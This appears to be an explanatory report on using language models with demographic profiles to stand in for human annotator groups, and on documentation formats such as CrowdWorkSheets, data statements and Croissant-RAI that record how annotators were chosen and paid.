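Recruiting enough people from a small group can be difficult and expensive. For *From Fallback to Frontline*, a study of toxic comments, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) recruited 97 non-binary people in the US on Prolific. This gave them about 15 direct ratings per comment, compared with about 54 each from women and men in an existing dataset. They paid $1.40 for rating 24 comments. For *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) spent $54 on tens of thousands of ratings from GPT-4o. At the Prolific rate, $54 would buy about 900 ratings.

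Requesters increasingly give models work that crowds used to do because models cost less. Some use sociodemographic prompting to include the views of a group they haven't recruited. They add a profile to the prompt, such as "you are a Black woman with a college degree", and ask the model to judge as that person would.

### Comparing a model with a group

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) is the most detailed test of such profiles. It used 23 models that anyone can download, with 4 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The models rated tweets for intimacy, Reddit comments for offensiveness and work emails for politeness, all on five-point scales. The 43,402 human ratings, from 971 annotators, came from the collection Orlikowski's team assembled in 2025, which includes POPQUORN.

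Each model rated the texts first without an annotator profile, then with profiles that gave one or two of gender, age, race and education. The researchers recorded the model's probability for each of the five answers and compared them with the ratings of annotators who fitted the profile. An average would hide some differences, as this example of one comment shows.

| Annotators | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
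|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 2.5 |
| Four women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 2.5 |

Earth Mover's Distance (EMD) measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to produce the other. To turn the men's ratings into the women's, 50% must move one step, from 2 to 1, and 25% must move two steps, from 3 to 5. The distance is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1. The largest possible distance on this scale is 4, so the researchers define

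similarity = 1 − EMD / 4

which is 0.75 here. A score of 1 means the distributions are identical. On this comment, the largest Llama model's similarity to the men rose from 0.76 without a profile to 0.91 with a male one. Its similarity to the women rose from 0.64 to 0.67 with a female one.

The score is less informative when only one member of a group rated a text, which often happened with Black and Asian annotators. Suppose 60% of a group would answer 1 and 40% would answer 2. If one randomly chosen member rated the text, a model that predicted this split exactly would score 0.88 on average, but a model that always predicted 1 would score 0.90. For small groups, the score therefore partly rewards guessing the typical answer instead of reproducing the group's disagreement.

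### Whose ratings do models match without a profile?

With the three tasks pooled, the models best matched white, college-educated annotators. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, scored 0.089 higher on similarity to white annotators than to Black annotators. The gap was 0.047 for instruction-tuned models, which are also trained to follow instructions. Similarity to men and similarity to women differed by less than 0.01.

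Part of the racial gap comes from having fewer Black annotators per text. When Occhipinti and colleagues kept one randomly chosen rating per group for each text, the base models' gaps mostly shrank and a few reversed. The tuned models' gaps also shrank, but all of the tuned models still matched white annotators better. The result for education depends on the task. On offensiveness, nine of the 12 tuned models best matched people with a high-school education or less.

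Earlier studies of POPQUORN also found that models were closer to white annotators. Sun, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, found this for nine older models, but compared them with group averages, which are noisier for small groups. Schäfer and colleagues avoided this problem by using individual ratings and allowing for differences between annotators. GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings were 0.22 points further from Black annotators' ratings than from white annotators', and Claude's were 0.19 points further.

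### What do the profiles change?

In Occhipinti and colleagues' study, adding a profile improved the match for 10 of the 11 base models, by an average of 0.014. For tuned models the average change was close to zero, because gains for some groups offset losses for others. Profiles brought these models' ratings closer to those of white people and men, but further from those of women and of Asian and Black annotators. The largest loss was on offensiveness, where the profile of a Black woman lowered similarity by 0.087, or about a third of a step on the five-point scale.

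The researchers describe this as helping majority groups and hurting minority groups. That description fits the results for race better than those for education, where the match improved for people with a high-school education and worsened for those with graduate degrees. The gains also depended on the profile's wording. When the researchers rewrote it as a first-person interview answer, tuned models' answers moved further from those of all 16 groups, including white people and men.

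The next table shows how the profiles changed the average offensiveness rating, converted to points on the five-point scale.

| Group | Group's actual difference from the average annotator | Change in base models | Change in tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.07 | −0.28 | −0.10 |
| Black | +0.21 | +0.02 | +0.32 |
| Men | +0.02 | −0.18 | −0.02 |
| Women | +0.01 | −0.10 | +0.16 |

Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that annotator profiles move tuned models towards a stereotype. Black annotators found the comments more offensive, and the models exaggerated this difference. The models also gave higher ratings when the profile described a woman, although women and men had rated the comments almost the same.

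But exaggeration alone can't explain the worse match for Black annotators. Their average was 0.21 above the overall human average, so if a model had started at the overall average, a rise of 0.32 would have brought it closer to theirs, only 0.11 too high. The tuned models' ratings must have been too high before the profile was added. On politeness, the models' ratings started too low, so profiles that raised them tended to improve the match, even for groups that gave lower ratings than average. A profile's effect therefore depends partly on errors the model makes regardless of the group.

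Results conflict on whether giving a model an annotator's demographic profile helps it predict that annotator's ratings. *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (2023) tested seven models on seven datasets and found that profiles could improve predictions. Sun and colleagues found that mentioning race helped GPT-3.5 predict Black annotators' offensiveness ratings, made no difference for GPT-4, and made both models worse at predicting Black annotators' politeness ratings. Schäfer and colleagues also tried profiles with irrelevant details, such as a zodiac sign and a house number. These sometimes changed the ratings more than demographic profiles did, though without a consistent pattern. A change in a model's answers is therefore not evidence that the answers now reflect a group's views.

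### Instruction tuning or the original training text?

Comparing 11 models before and after instruction tuning led Occhipinti and colleagues to suspect the tuning. Subtracting one profile's effect from another's removes any change shared by all profiles. In the table above, Black annotators rated the comments 0.28 points more offensive than white annotators did. The difference between the matching profiles was 0.30 for base models and 0.42 for tuned ones. Female and male annotators hardly differed in their ratings, but the difference between their profiles was less than 0.1 for base models and nearly 0.2 for tuned ones.

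Amin and colleagues found a related change when they asked models what percentage of women would find a comment toxic. The average bias of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model rose from about 1 percentage point before tuning to about 10 after. They suggest that safety training makes models more cautious, but neither study separates the effect of safety training from that of the rest of tuning. Occhipinti's team also gave the same prompts to tuned models in chat format and to base models as plain text, which may account for some of the difference between them.

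Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, instead suspect the text that models originally learn from. They tested four tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on four datasets of harmful content, without any profiles. They scored how far each human label diverged from the model's prediction, and summarised each annotator's scores in three numbers. They summarised the model in the same way to create a "ghost annotator", using only the texts where it chose a label that no person had chosen. They then ranked the annotators of the D3CODE comments by similarity to the ghost and checked how many members of each group were in the closest quarter.

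If group membership made no difference, about 25% of each group would be in that quarter. When the ghost came from one of the other three datasets, the figure was about 22% for men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and 29% for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. The figures were almost the same for all four models, so Lai and colleagues infer that the models' shared training text under-represents African views.

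The evidence for this is weak. There were 169 men in the African group, so 22% is about 37 people instead of the expected 42, which could easily be chance. The near-identical figures might also mean that the method is barely sensitive to differences between models. When the ghost came from D3CODE itself, the results varied between models, and for one model 27% of the same men were in the closest quarter. The study included no base models, so it can't separate the effects of the original text from those of tuning.

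### Estimating a percentage instead of playing a person

Amin and colleagues report better results from asking a model to estimate a group's average answer. A single estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of direct ratings by three to five women. Models were also more accurate than people asked to make the same estimate.

Three to five ratings is a low standard, because a percentage based on so few people can easily be off by 20 points or more. But many datasets have no more than four or five ratings per group, so a model's estimate could still be useful. The result also fits Wang and colleagues' finding that demographic profiles help more with averages than with individuals.

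The models were less reliable at estimating how groups differ. When people estimated the difference between men's and non-binary people's views of each comment, their estimates correlated at 0.31 with the real differences. For three of the models, the correlation was below 0.08. Errors also tended to be larger for less common groups. Letting a model reason before answering sometimes made its estimates worse. One model reasoned that a comment calling men trash was not aimed at non-binary people, and estimated that 42% of them would find it toxic, but 89% did.

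Even an accurate estimate is only evidence of a group's views. It can't give a decision the authority that Coyne associates with a representative panel, because nobody from the group has taken part. Amin and colleagues also accept that the people affected by some decisions need to take part in them.

Their tests included GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, but Occhipinti's and Lai's teams tested no frontier models. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) tried profiles on several leading models of early 2026. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, when they used the models to estimate how demographic groups judged offensiveness in POPQUORN.

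| Model | No profile | With profile | With a few rated examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 18.7 | 18.4 | 13.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 13.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4 | 14.3 | 5.0 |

Profiles made almost no difference for two of the models and made the third worse. Examples of human ratings helped two of the three.

### Correcting a model with a few human labels

Mehrotra and colleagues therefore combine the two sources. A model labels every text, people from each group label a small sample, and the researchers use the sample to correct the model's average for that group:

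corrected average = model's average on all texts + (people's average on the sample − model's average on the sample)

Suppose a model labels 50% of 1,000 comments offensive. Members of a group label 50 of those comments and call 30% offensive, while the model calls 55% of the same 50 offensive. The corrected estimate is 50 + (30 − 55) = 25%. It is lower than the members' 30% because the sample happened to contain a larger share of comments that the model labeled offensive than the full set did. The full method also relies less on the model when its labels poorly predict people's labels.

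The researchers added a method for choosing whose labels to collect. They collected the first 100 of 200 human labels at random, used them to predict which groups the model misjudged most, and then collected more labels from those groups. They also weighted the labels to allow for the unequal sampling. The table shows the average errors for GPT-5.2 on offensiveness, in percentage points.

| Method | Aged 18–34 | Aged 35–49 | Aged 50 and over |
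|---|---|---|---|
| Model with profile | 13.1 | 17.5 | 28.4 |
| Model with examples | 8.0 | 10.1 | 24.5 |
| Corrected, human labels collected at random | 2.4 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Corrected, more labels from misjudged groups | 7.3 | 5.6 | 5.2 |

Correction greatly reduced the errors, but targeting the misjudged groups added little. Targeting slightly improved the estimate for the oldest group and made the other two worse. On politeness, where the model was already more accurate, even random correction reduced the average error only from 7.0 points with a profile to 6.4.

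The study doesn't report how accurate the human labels would have been without the model. The random sample had about 22 labels from people aged 50 and over. If about a third of that group's ratings were "offensive", a simple average of 22 labels would typically be off by about seven points, not much worse than the 5.6 points with the model. Most of the improvement may therefore come from the human labels.

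Targeting can help only if the model's errors differ between groups. Mehrotra and colleagues found no such difference in datasets on irony and hate speech, so they didn't test the method on them. The correction also applies only to a group's average over a collection of texts. It could show that older people find fewer comments offensive than the model predicts, but not which comments, so a requester who needs a label for each comment would still have to ask people or use the model's uncorrected labels.

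## What does CrowdWorkSheets ask dataset makers to record?

Users of a finished dataset see the labels but often know nothing about the instructions, the pay or the annotators. Requesters can record these details in CrowdWorkSheets, a form with 25 questions. The form also lists points to consider at each stage, so requesters can use it to plan a dataset as well as describe one.

### Origin and purpose

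In *Whose Ground Truth?*, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Denton, Díaz and colleagues (2021) reviewed research on crowdworkers and made recommendations for dataset makers. They advised them to use an existing documentation format. A year later, Díaz and colleagues, including all five of the earlier researchers, argued that general formats could not deal with every ethical problem, and published CrowdWorkSheets, a format specifically for crowdsourced annotation. Google funded the work, and two of the researchers were at Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective API.

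Both papers share two concerns, the first of which is who the annotators are. Díaz and colleagues cite research showing that more than 60% of US crowdworkers were women, while in most of the world the majority were men. A requester who changes which countries a task is open to may therefore change the gender balance unintentionally. Díaz and colleagues add that relevant experience does not always match demographic categories, so a count of men and women may miss what matters for a task.

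The other concern is how platforms and requesters treat annotators. In the studies that Díaz and colleagues cite, the median worker on Mechanical Turk earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage. For every hour of paid work, crowdworkers spent another 18 minutes on unpaid work such as looking for tasks. Some platforms let requesters use work they had rejected and not paid for. These studies are from the 2010s, and Mechanical Turk has since closed, but there is still reason to ask about pay, because people who are short of money and afraid of having their work rejected may label differently from people who are neither.

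### The 25 questions

The questions follow five stages of making a dataset. The table paraphrases them.

| Stage | What the requester records |
|---|---|
| Task formulation | Which parts of the task are subjective? |
| | What do you assume about the annotators? |
| | How did you choose the wording of the instructions and check that it was clear? |
| | What risks did the task pose, and did annotators know about them beforehand? |
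| | What exactly did the instructions say? |
| Selecting annotators | Should some perspectives be privileged, and how did you find them? |
| | Would some perspectives be harmful to include, and how did you screen them out? |
| | Did you select people by sociodemographic characteristics, and how? |
| | What summary statistics do you have on these characteristics? |
| | Might these characteristics have affected the labels, and why? |
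| | Do the annotators include the communities that a model trained on the data may affect? |
| Platform and infrastructure | Which platform did you use? |
| | Why did you choose it? |
| | Could it supply the annotators you needed? |
| | How could annotators communicate with you, and how did this affect the labels? |
| | How much did you pay, and by what standard? |
| Analysis and evaluation | What counts as a good annotation, and how did you check? |
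| | Did you analyse patterns of disagreement, and what did you find? |
| | Did you look for the sources of disagreement? |
| | How do individual responses relate to the published labels? |
| Release and maintenance | Might the labels change over time, and will you update them? |
| | Which changes in conditions or definitions would make the dataset less useful? |
| | Will you track or restrict its use? |
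| | Did annotators know how you would release the data, and will you tell them about changes? |
| | Can annotators withdraw their data later? |

For a subjective task, the exact instructions are probably the most useful of these answers, because they let a user check whether annotators gave their own opinions or applied the requester's rules. The instructions for the Fox News tweet were unclear on this point, but a user can't tell this from the gold label.

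The answers about quality and about the published labels are most useful together, because they show which responses the requester threw out and what happened to the rest. If a requester removed annotators who often disagreed with the others, their removal partly explains any high agreement in the finished dataset.

Demographic statistics show which groups are missing, but not how the labels would change if the requester added them. A user who learns that a dataset had few annotators over 60 has a reason to test it on older people, but can't use that statistic alone to correct the labels.

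The release stage matters because language changes. A word may become a slur, or a targeted group may reclaim one. Users who know when annotators labelled the data can judge whether the labels are out of date. Díaz and colleagues also mention tasks that depend on legal definitions or medical standards, which institutions may later revise.

CrowdWorkSheets doesn't explicitly ask how many people labelled each item, which a user needs to know to judge how reliable a majority vote is. It also doesn't ask why the requester chose the answer categories or how the labelling questions appeared on the screen, though Kern's team found that layout alone changed how often people called tweets offensive. A careful requester could include these details in other answers, and Díaz and colleagues intend the form to complement general dataset documentation rather than replace it.

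### Perspectives to privilege and to exclude

The questions about privileged and harmful perspectives are the most unusual part of the form. Díaz and colleagues argue that there is no single correct way to choose annotators, and that the choice should depend on the dataset's purpose rather than on speed or convenience. A requester who accepts the first people to respond still favours some perspectives without having decided to. To answer the two questions, the requester must state and defend a choice, which users of the dataset can then disagree with.

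A demographic table doesn't show how annotators were selected. Two datasets could have identical tables even if one requester recruited people who had been harassed online and the other rejected everyone who disagreed with the research team. Sap's results on anti-Black posts suggest that selecting annotators by attitude could affect the labels more than a racial quota would.

Not every task needs a privileged perspective. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends recruiting people with an "insider perspective" if annotators have some freedom to decide what counts as hate, but considers any annotators suitable if a precise codebook defines it. The high agreement that Röttger's team achieved with detailed guidelines partly supports this. But a codebook helps only if annotators recognise what they are looking at. Someone who can't tell a threat from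 mourning can't reliably apply a precise rule against threats, which is why Patton's team wanted annotators who knew the Chicago neighbourhoods.

Seeking out a marginalised group also carries risks for its members. Díaz and colleagues cite research on "predatory inclusion", in which dataset makers include people from such groups without enough thought about how to collect and use their data.

Requesters have interpreted "perspective" loosely. For example, Meta used CrowdWorkSheets for *Segment Anything* (2023), which presents a model that outlines objects in photographs. When asked about privileged perspectives, Meta answered that the annotators had done image annotation before. This is a skill rather than a point of view, but the answer is reasonable for a task of tracing outlines.

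Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023) answered only "No" for *FACET*, a Meta dataset for testing whether image models work equally well on different people. Yet elsewhere on the form they explain that they relaxed their English requirement and translated the instructions into Spanish to get a more diverse group of annotators to judge skin tone. They had sought out more perspectives but didn't treat this as an answer to the question.

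### A hypothetical dataset of 20,000 tweets

Díaz and colleagues illustrate the form with an invented research team that wants to publish 20,000 English tweets, rated for toxicity on a four-point scale, for academic research on content moderation. Each member first does 50 of the annotation tasks to find problems with the definition of toxicity. The team then tries several wordings in small pilot studies and keeps the one annotators find least confusing. It deliberately leaves the definition somewhat open and tells annotators that it expects disagreement and wants their personal judgement.

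The team gives priority to people with direct experience of online harassment. It defines this broadly to include people who have been harassed themselves, people who have seen content that threatened or disparaged a group they belong to, forum moderators, and anyone else who has felt personally affected by harmful content. The team also aims for roughly equal numbers of men and women and reserves at least 10% of places for people over 65.

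The team considers some perspectives harmful, such as those of people who take part in hateful online communities. To exclude these perspectives, it picks several tweets that its members agree are unambiguously toxic and rejects any applicant who doesn't label them as toxic.

Annotators who pass receive batches of 40 questions. Five are checks: one tests attention, two repeat earlier tweets, and two are tweets that the team labelled in advance as inoffensive or highly offensive. The team discards any batch with two or more wrong answers to the checks, which removes 12% of the data. It publishes all the remaining responses without combining them into gold labels.

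### How the screening affects the labels

The entry test measures whether applicants use the word "toxic" as the team does, so it may not exclude the people it is meant to exclude. Someone who takes part in a hateful community may know that other people consider a tweet toxic, and label it that way to get the work.

It can also exclude people who have done nothing hateful. The case doesn't give the number of test tweets, but if there are five and an applicant has a 90% chance of calling each one toxic, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Because the team shows tweets without the surrounding conversation, an applicant might miss one by reading a slur as a joke between friends.

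All the test tweets are toxic, so the test removes only people who are too lenient by the team's standard, and someone who calls every tweet toxic would pass. The team expects people who have experienced harassment to see more toxicity than others do. If they do, recruitment and screening both push the labels toward "toxic". But the studies by Munir's team and by Waseem give little support to that expectation, so screening may affect the labels more than recruitment does.

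The checks within each batch can also remove dissenters. Xu and Jurgens cite a 25% rate of inconsistency for other language tasks. If all annotators change their answers to a repeated tweet at that rate and pass the attention check, their chance of losing a batch depends on whether they agree with the team's labels for the two tweets labelled in advance.

| Annotator | What loses the batch | Chance |
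|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the team on both | Changing both repeated answers | 0.25² = 6% |
| Disagrees with the team on one | Changing either repeated answer | 1 − 0.75² = 44% |

The two annotators are equally consistent, but the second loses seven times as many batches. If the team has chosen tweets that no careful person would dispute, few people will be in the second annotator's position. But in the case as written, the only evidence that the team has chosen such tweets is that its members agree with each other.

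Gustafson and colleagues used a similar filter in practice. Asked about harmful perspectives, they answered that annotators with a clear bias would probably have failed the training, where the researchers scored everyone against the researchers' own labels. This is a sensible way to check whether someone can draw a box around a person, but it makes less sense for skin tone, which the researchers describe as subjective. They published three people's judgements of each person's skin tone because they considered a range more accurate than a single value. The training might still have excluded people who perceived skin tone differently from the researchers.

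The invented team can reply that every dataset contains somebody's view, and that it has at least declared its own. People affected by online harm are a sensible group to consult about toxicity, and users can read the labels as the judgements of members of that group who agree with the team about the clearest cases. This is a good defence if users read the labels that way. But the team told annotators that it wanted their personal judgement and expected disagreement, so a user could easily mistake the dataset for an open survey of opinion. Publishing the test tweets and the number of applicants who failed would help prevent this. The team promises to make its whole annotation process public, but the case does not include the number who failed.

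Two other answers are also too optimistic. The team accepts that some annotators will rush and give the labels they think it wants, but assumes that these labels are spread at random. They probably wouldn't be, because people who got the job by calling tweets toxic have a clue about what the team wants, and their guesses would lean toward "toxic".

The team also reports low overall agreement, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.25, but high agreement within many demographic groups whose answers differ from the majority's. These results are invented, and members of real groups rarely agree this much. Even in the D3CODE region with the highest ratio of agreement, two people agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance.

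### Anonymity or withdrawal

Two answers in the case appear to contradict each other about whether anyone can connect annotators with their labels. On risks, the team says it told annotators about the steps it took to keep their responses separate from their demographic information. On published labels, it says it released every response with the demographics of the person who gave it, in categories broad enough that nobody had a unique profile. An annotator who relied on the first answer might object to this release.

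Under the last question, the team says it cannot link individual annotators to specific responses, so annotators cannot withdraw their labels. It tells them this in advance and lets them stop at any time. The team can still publish demographics if it attaches a few broad categories, such as an age band, to each response and leaves out any number that identifies the annotator.

A file that gives annotators' broad demographic categories but no annotator IDs protects privacy, but it also limits what researchers can learn about groups. They could compare the average ratings of older and younger annotators, but not tell whether 40 ratings came from 40 people or from one unusually strict person. They therefore couldn't adjust for differences in individual strictness, as Maurer's team did with POPQUORN. They also couldn't train a model to predict each annotator's labels, or check whether a few people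 had supplied most of the data. Broad categories also hide small groups, whose views researchers may most want to study.

A random code for each annotator would solve part of the problem. The code would appear beside all of that person's labels, and only the annotator would know whose it was. An annotator who wanted to withdraw could send the team the code without giving a name, and researchers could see which labels came from the same person. But a long series of one person's judgements, with even broad demographics attached, offers more clues to who they are. Withdrawal also works much better before publication, because the team can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

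The forms for *Segment Anything*, *FACET* and *SAM 3* (a later Meta model, from 2025, that finds objects matching a phrase) all answer "No" to the question about withdrawal and give no reason. The question at least lets users know that annotators could not withdraw.

### Vague and informative answers

The form sets no minimum standard for an answer, so its usefulness depends on how much requesters choose to reveal. In its answer on pay, *Segment Anything* reports that annotators received an hourly wage set by the vendor that employed them, and that the vendor was a Certified B Corporation, a status for companies that meet certain social and environmental standards. *SAM 2* (2024), the next model in the series, and *SAM 3* also report an hourly wage set by the vendor. A user can learn from these answers that annotators weren't paid by the item, and so had less reason to rush, but not how much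 they earned.

The invented team gives a much more informative answer. It aimed to pay at least $25 an hour, based on a published estimate of the living wage for a single adult. It paid $6.25 for a batch of 40 tweets, designed each batch to take no more than 15 minutes, and checked the timing during the work. A user of the dataset can work out that annotators had about 22 seconds per tweet, which is enough to read it but perhaps not to look up an unfamiliar term.

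Paying annotators well is expensive at this scale. With five checks in each batch, 20,000 tweets fill about 571 batches, so one rating of every tweet costs nearly $3,600 and five ratings cost nearly $18,000. These costs help explain why the team says it had to limit the number of tweets.

Answers about whether annotators' backgrounds affected the labels also vary in quality. *Segment Anything* had 130 annotators, all in Kenya, and its form states that their sociodemographic characteristics had no meaningful effect. This may well be true, since the annotators only outlined objects and didn't name them, but the form gives no reason, although the question asks for one.

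For *SAM 3*, annotators had to mark everything in an image that matched a phrase. They worked in the Asia-Pacific region and in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. According to the form, their backgrounds may have had some effect, because what a word means and what a thing looks like can vary by region. A user therefore knows to be careful with labels for phrases whose meaning varies from place to place.

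An even better answer would include a measurement. For example, Meta could have had annotators in two regions label the same 500 images and reported how often the two groups disagreed, compared with two random groups from a single region. Users would then know the size of the effect as well as its likely cause.

### Is the form itself well designed?

Díaz and colleagues did not test CrowdWorkSheets. They report no interviews with dataset makers, no trial of the form on a real dataset, and no experiment on whether reading a completed form helped users understand a dataset better. They advise requesters to pilot task instructions before the main job, but report no pilot of their own questions, and the paper has no limitations section. They describe the answers in the invented case as one valid set among many.

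In *Documenting Data Production Processes*, Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2022) started with the workers instead. Over two and a half years they worked with two companies, in Argentina and Bulgaria, that collect and annotate data for clients. They conducted 33 interviews, ran five design workshops and discussed prototypes with the participants. The participants wanted documentation to give workers information about the task, the team and the pay, and to give requesters the workers' feedback.

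In CrowdWorkSheets, the requester writes the answers and dataset users read them. The requester even answers the question about how annotators could communicate with the requester. In its answer, *Segment Anything* reports that weekly feedback greatly improved speed and quality. This is the research team's opinion, and the annotators might agree or might have found the targets exhausting.

Miceli and colleagues also argue that a standard form describes a dataset at one moment, while the work behind it keeps changing. For example, the *SAM 3* team often updated its guidelines as difficult cases came up, so it cannot answer the question about the exact instructions with a single document. Its published answer only summarises the tasks. A dated record of each change would let users see which rules applied to which labels.

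The two groups studied different kinds of work. Employees of an outsourcing company have managers and colleagues and may stay for years, so they can help to write its documentation. Thousands of anonymous people who each spend 15 minutes on a task can't easily do the same, so for crowdsourcing it seems reasonable to use a form that one requester can complete alone, like CrowdWorkSheets. Such a form may also be more likely to be filled in. But Meta used CrowdWorkSheets for annotators who worked full time and met the research team every week.

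*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* warns that research focused on individual annotators may blame workers for problems that their employers and clients create. CrowdWorkSheets avoids much of this, because most of its questions are about the requester's own decisions. But it has no question about who commissioned the dataset, or whether annotators could challenge the categories. One inexpensive improvement would be to show annotators the completed form before publication and print their corrections beside the requester's answers. Annotators would know, for example, whether 40 tweets really took 15 minutes.

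## How do other documentation formats and rules treat annotators?

Requesters who don't use CrowdWorkSheets may still have to describe their annotation work. General dataset documentation formats cover annotation, some research conferences require authors to describe it, and EU law has rules on labelling for certain AI systems. Nearly all of these deal with the labelling procedure, but they differ in how much requesters must disclose about the annotators.

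### Four formats compared

Bender and Friedman proposed data statements in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018) to help developers notice when a dataset drawn from one population was a poor basis for technology meant for another. The current version comes from McMillan-Major and Bender's *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements* (2024). In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues wrote a set of questions for datasets of any kind. Data Cards, which Google researchers introduced in 2022, are summaries with short entries under fixed headings.

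The Responsible NLP Checklist is for authors of research papers rather than dataset makers in general. It comes from ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

| Format | What the requester records about annotators | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Data statements | Age, gender, race or ethnicity, socioeconomic status, first languages, proficiency in the language of the data, number of annotators, relevant training | Prose |
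| Datasheets | Who collected the data (such as students or crowdworkers) and what they earned; whether anyone labelled the data, and how | Prose |
| Data Cards | Type of workforce, tasks and instructions; annotators' expertise, languages, locations and genders | Short entries |
| ACL checklist | Full instructions and warnings about risks; recruitment and pay; consent; ethics review; basic demographics and location | Yes or no, with a section number or a reason |

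Data statements require the most detail about annotators' backgrounds, and they require the same details about the people who wrote the guidelines. CrowdWorkSheets has no question about guideline writers' backgrounds. Yet Röttger's experiment suggests that when guidelines are detailed enough to bring annotators close to agreement, the writers' views may matter more than the annotators' own.

McMillan-Major and Bender expect requesters to use these details while planning a dataset. A requester who knows whose language the dataset contains can hire annotators with similar backgrounds, or write guidelines that allow for differences in background. In the Chicago project on gang-involved young people, for example, a draft data statement would have shown early on that graduate students were labelling posts by people whose lives were very different from their own.

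Their guide also says that requesters who lack a detail must state that it is missing. To protect privacy, it recommends publishing demographics only as totals for the whole dataset, and as ranges if the group is small. This conflicts with the advice of Prabhakaran's team to release annotators' backgrounds alongside individual labels where a requester can do so responsibly.

Datasheets cover pay but not annotators' demographics. Most datasheet questions about people concern the people the data describes. One is whether people who consented to the use of their data can later revoke that consent, and CrowdWorkSheets extends this question to annotators.

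ACL authors have to complete the checklist when they submit a paper. The organisers introduced it in ACL Rolling Review's *Arr Changes December* (2021) as a way to "inform and educate". Authors may answer "no" if they explain why, and a "no" is not in itself a reason for rejection. But the organisers reject papers without review if authors systematically give neither a section number nor a reason. Since the 2025 EMNLP conference, they have also published completed checklists with accepted papers, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

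For a subjective task, the checklist's most useful requirement is probably that authors report the full instructions given to annotators. The item on demographics is less clear because its heading refers to annotators, but its guidance is mostly about the people who wrote the dataset's text. An author who describes only the writers might think that is enough. None of the five items on annotators covers disagreement or how the requester combined annotators' votes, so an author could answer "yes" to all five and still publish only majority labels from people who hardly agreed.

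### A format that software can read

Croissant is a documentation format for both software and people. It lists a dataset's files, columns and licence in a fixed structure, so that search engines can index the dataset and programs can load it. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (Jain, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Croissant-RAI, an extension with 20 fields about how people made a dataset and what risks it carries. These fields are based on existing formats, including Data Cards and CrowdWorkSheets.

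Six of the fields are specifically about annotation. The table shows how MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) fills them in for DICES-350, the set of 350 chatbot conversations that Aroyo's team had people judge for safety.

| Field | Purpose | Entry for DICES-350, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| dataAnnotationProtocol | The task and how annotators produced the labels | Six sets of questions, on legibility, harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations |
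| dataAnnotationPlatform | The platform or tool | "Crowdworker annotators with task specific UI" |
| dataAnnotationAnalysis | Disagreement, and how individual answers relate to the published labels | 123 people recruited and 19 removed for poor work; experts also rated every conversation |
| annotationsPerItem | Number of human labels per item | 104 ratings per conversation, on 16 criteria |
| annotatorDemographics | Annotators' characteristics | 57 women and 47 men; 27 from Generation X or older, 28 millennials and 49 from Generation Z; 21 Asian, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 13 multiracial and 25 white |
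| machineAnnotationTools | Software that labelled the data | No entry |

This record is more informative than most of Meta's CrowdWorkSheets answers. It states how many annotators the researchers removed and why, and how many people judged each conversation, which CrowdWorkSheets doesn't explicitly cover. But the platform entry doesn't name a platform, and the demographic entry gives separate totals for race and gender, so the number of Black women could be anything from 0 to 23. Aroyo also helped develop Croissant-RAI, so the record is probably better than one a typical requester would write.

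Jain and colleagues took much of their description of the analysis field from CrowdWorkSheets, in places almost word for word. They left out most of what concerns annotators as workers. Roughly half of the 25 CrowdWorkSheets questions have no field of their own:

- **The task:** which parts are subjective, what the requester assumes about annotators, how the requester tested the wording, and what risks annotators faced.
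- **Selection:** which perspectives the requester favoured or excluded.
- **Working conditions:** why the requester chose the platform, whether it could supply suitable people, how annotators could communicate with the requester, and how much they earned.
- **Release:** whether annotators knew how the requester would release the data, and whether they can withdraw their labels.

Requesters can put any of this in the protocol field, which accepts free text, but software could not reliably find it there. Someone looking for datasets whose annotators earned a living wage would have to read every entry.

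The specification also contains a copying error. Its example for ROOTS, a large multilingual text collection used to train the language model BLOOM, repeats the DICES entry for biases word for word. The entry therefore describes ratings for hate speech and misinformation, which ROOTS doesn't have, and a limited choice of annotator demographics. Anyone who knew the dataset would see the mistake, but software that checks only whether the field contains text would accept the entry.

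A newer version of the core Croissant format can describe annotators in much more detail. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) includes an example that links each image label to the annotator's identification number, gender and age. With a file like this, software could count the women over 50 and calculate how often they disagreed with everyone else. It could also adjust for how strict each annotator was, as Maurer's team did. But this detail carries the privacy risk that led McMillan-Major and Bender to prefer totals.

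### The NeurIPS 2026 rule

Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, announced that authors who submit a dataset to that track of the conference must include responsible-AI metadata in its Croissant file. NeurIPS (2026) lists eight compulsory entries in its hosting guidelines:

1. The dataset's limitations.
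2. Known or suspected biases.
3. Personal or sensitive information.
4. The uses for which the authors have evidence that the data is valid.
5. Possible social effects.
6. Whether the dataset contains synthetic data.
7. The datasets from which the authors derived it.
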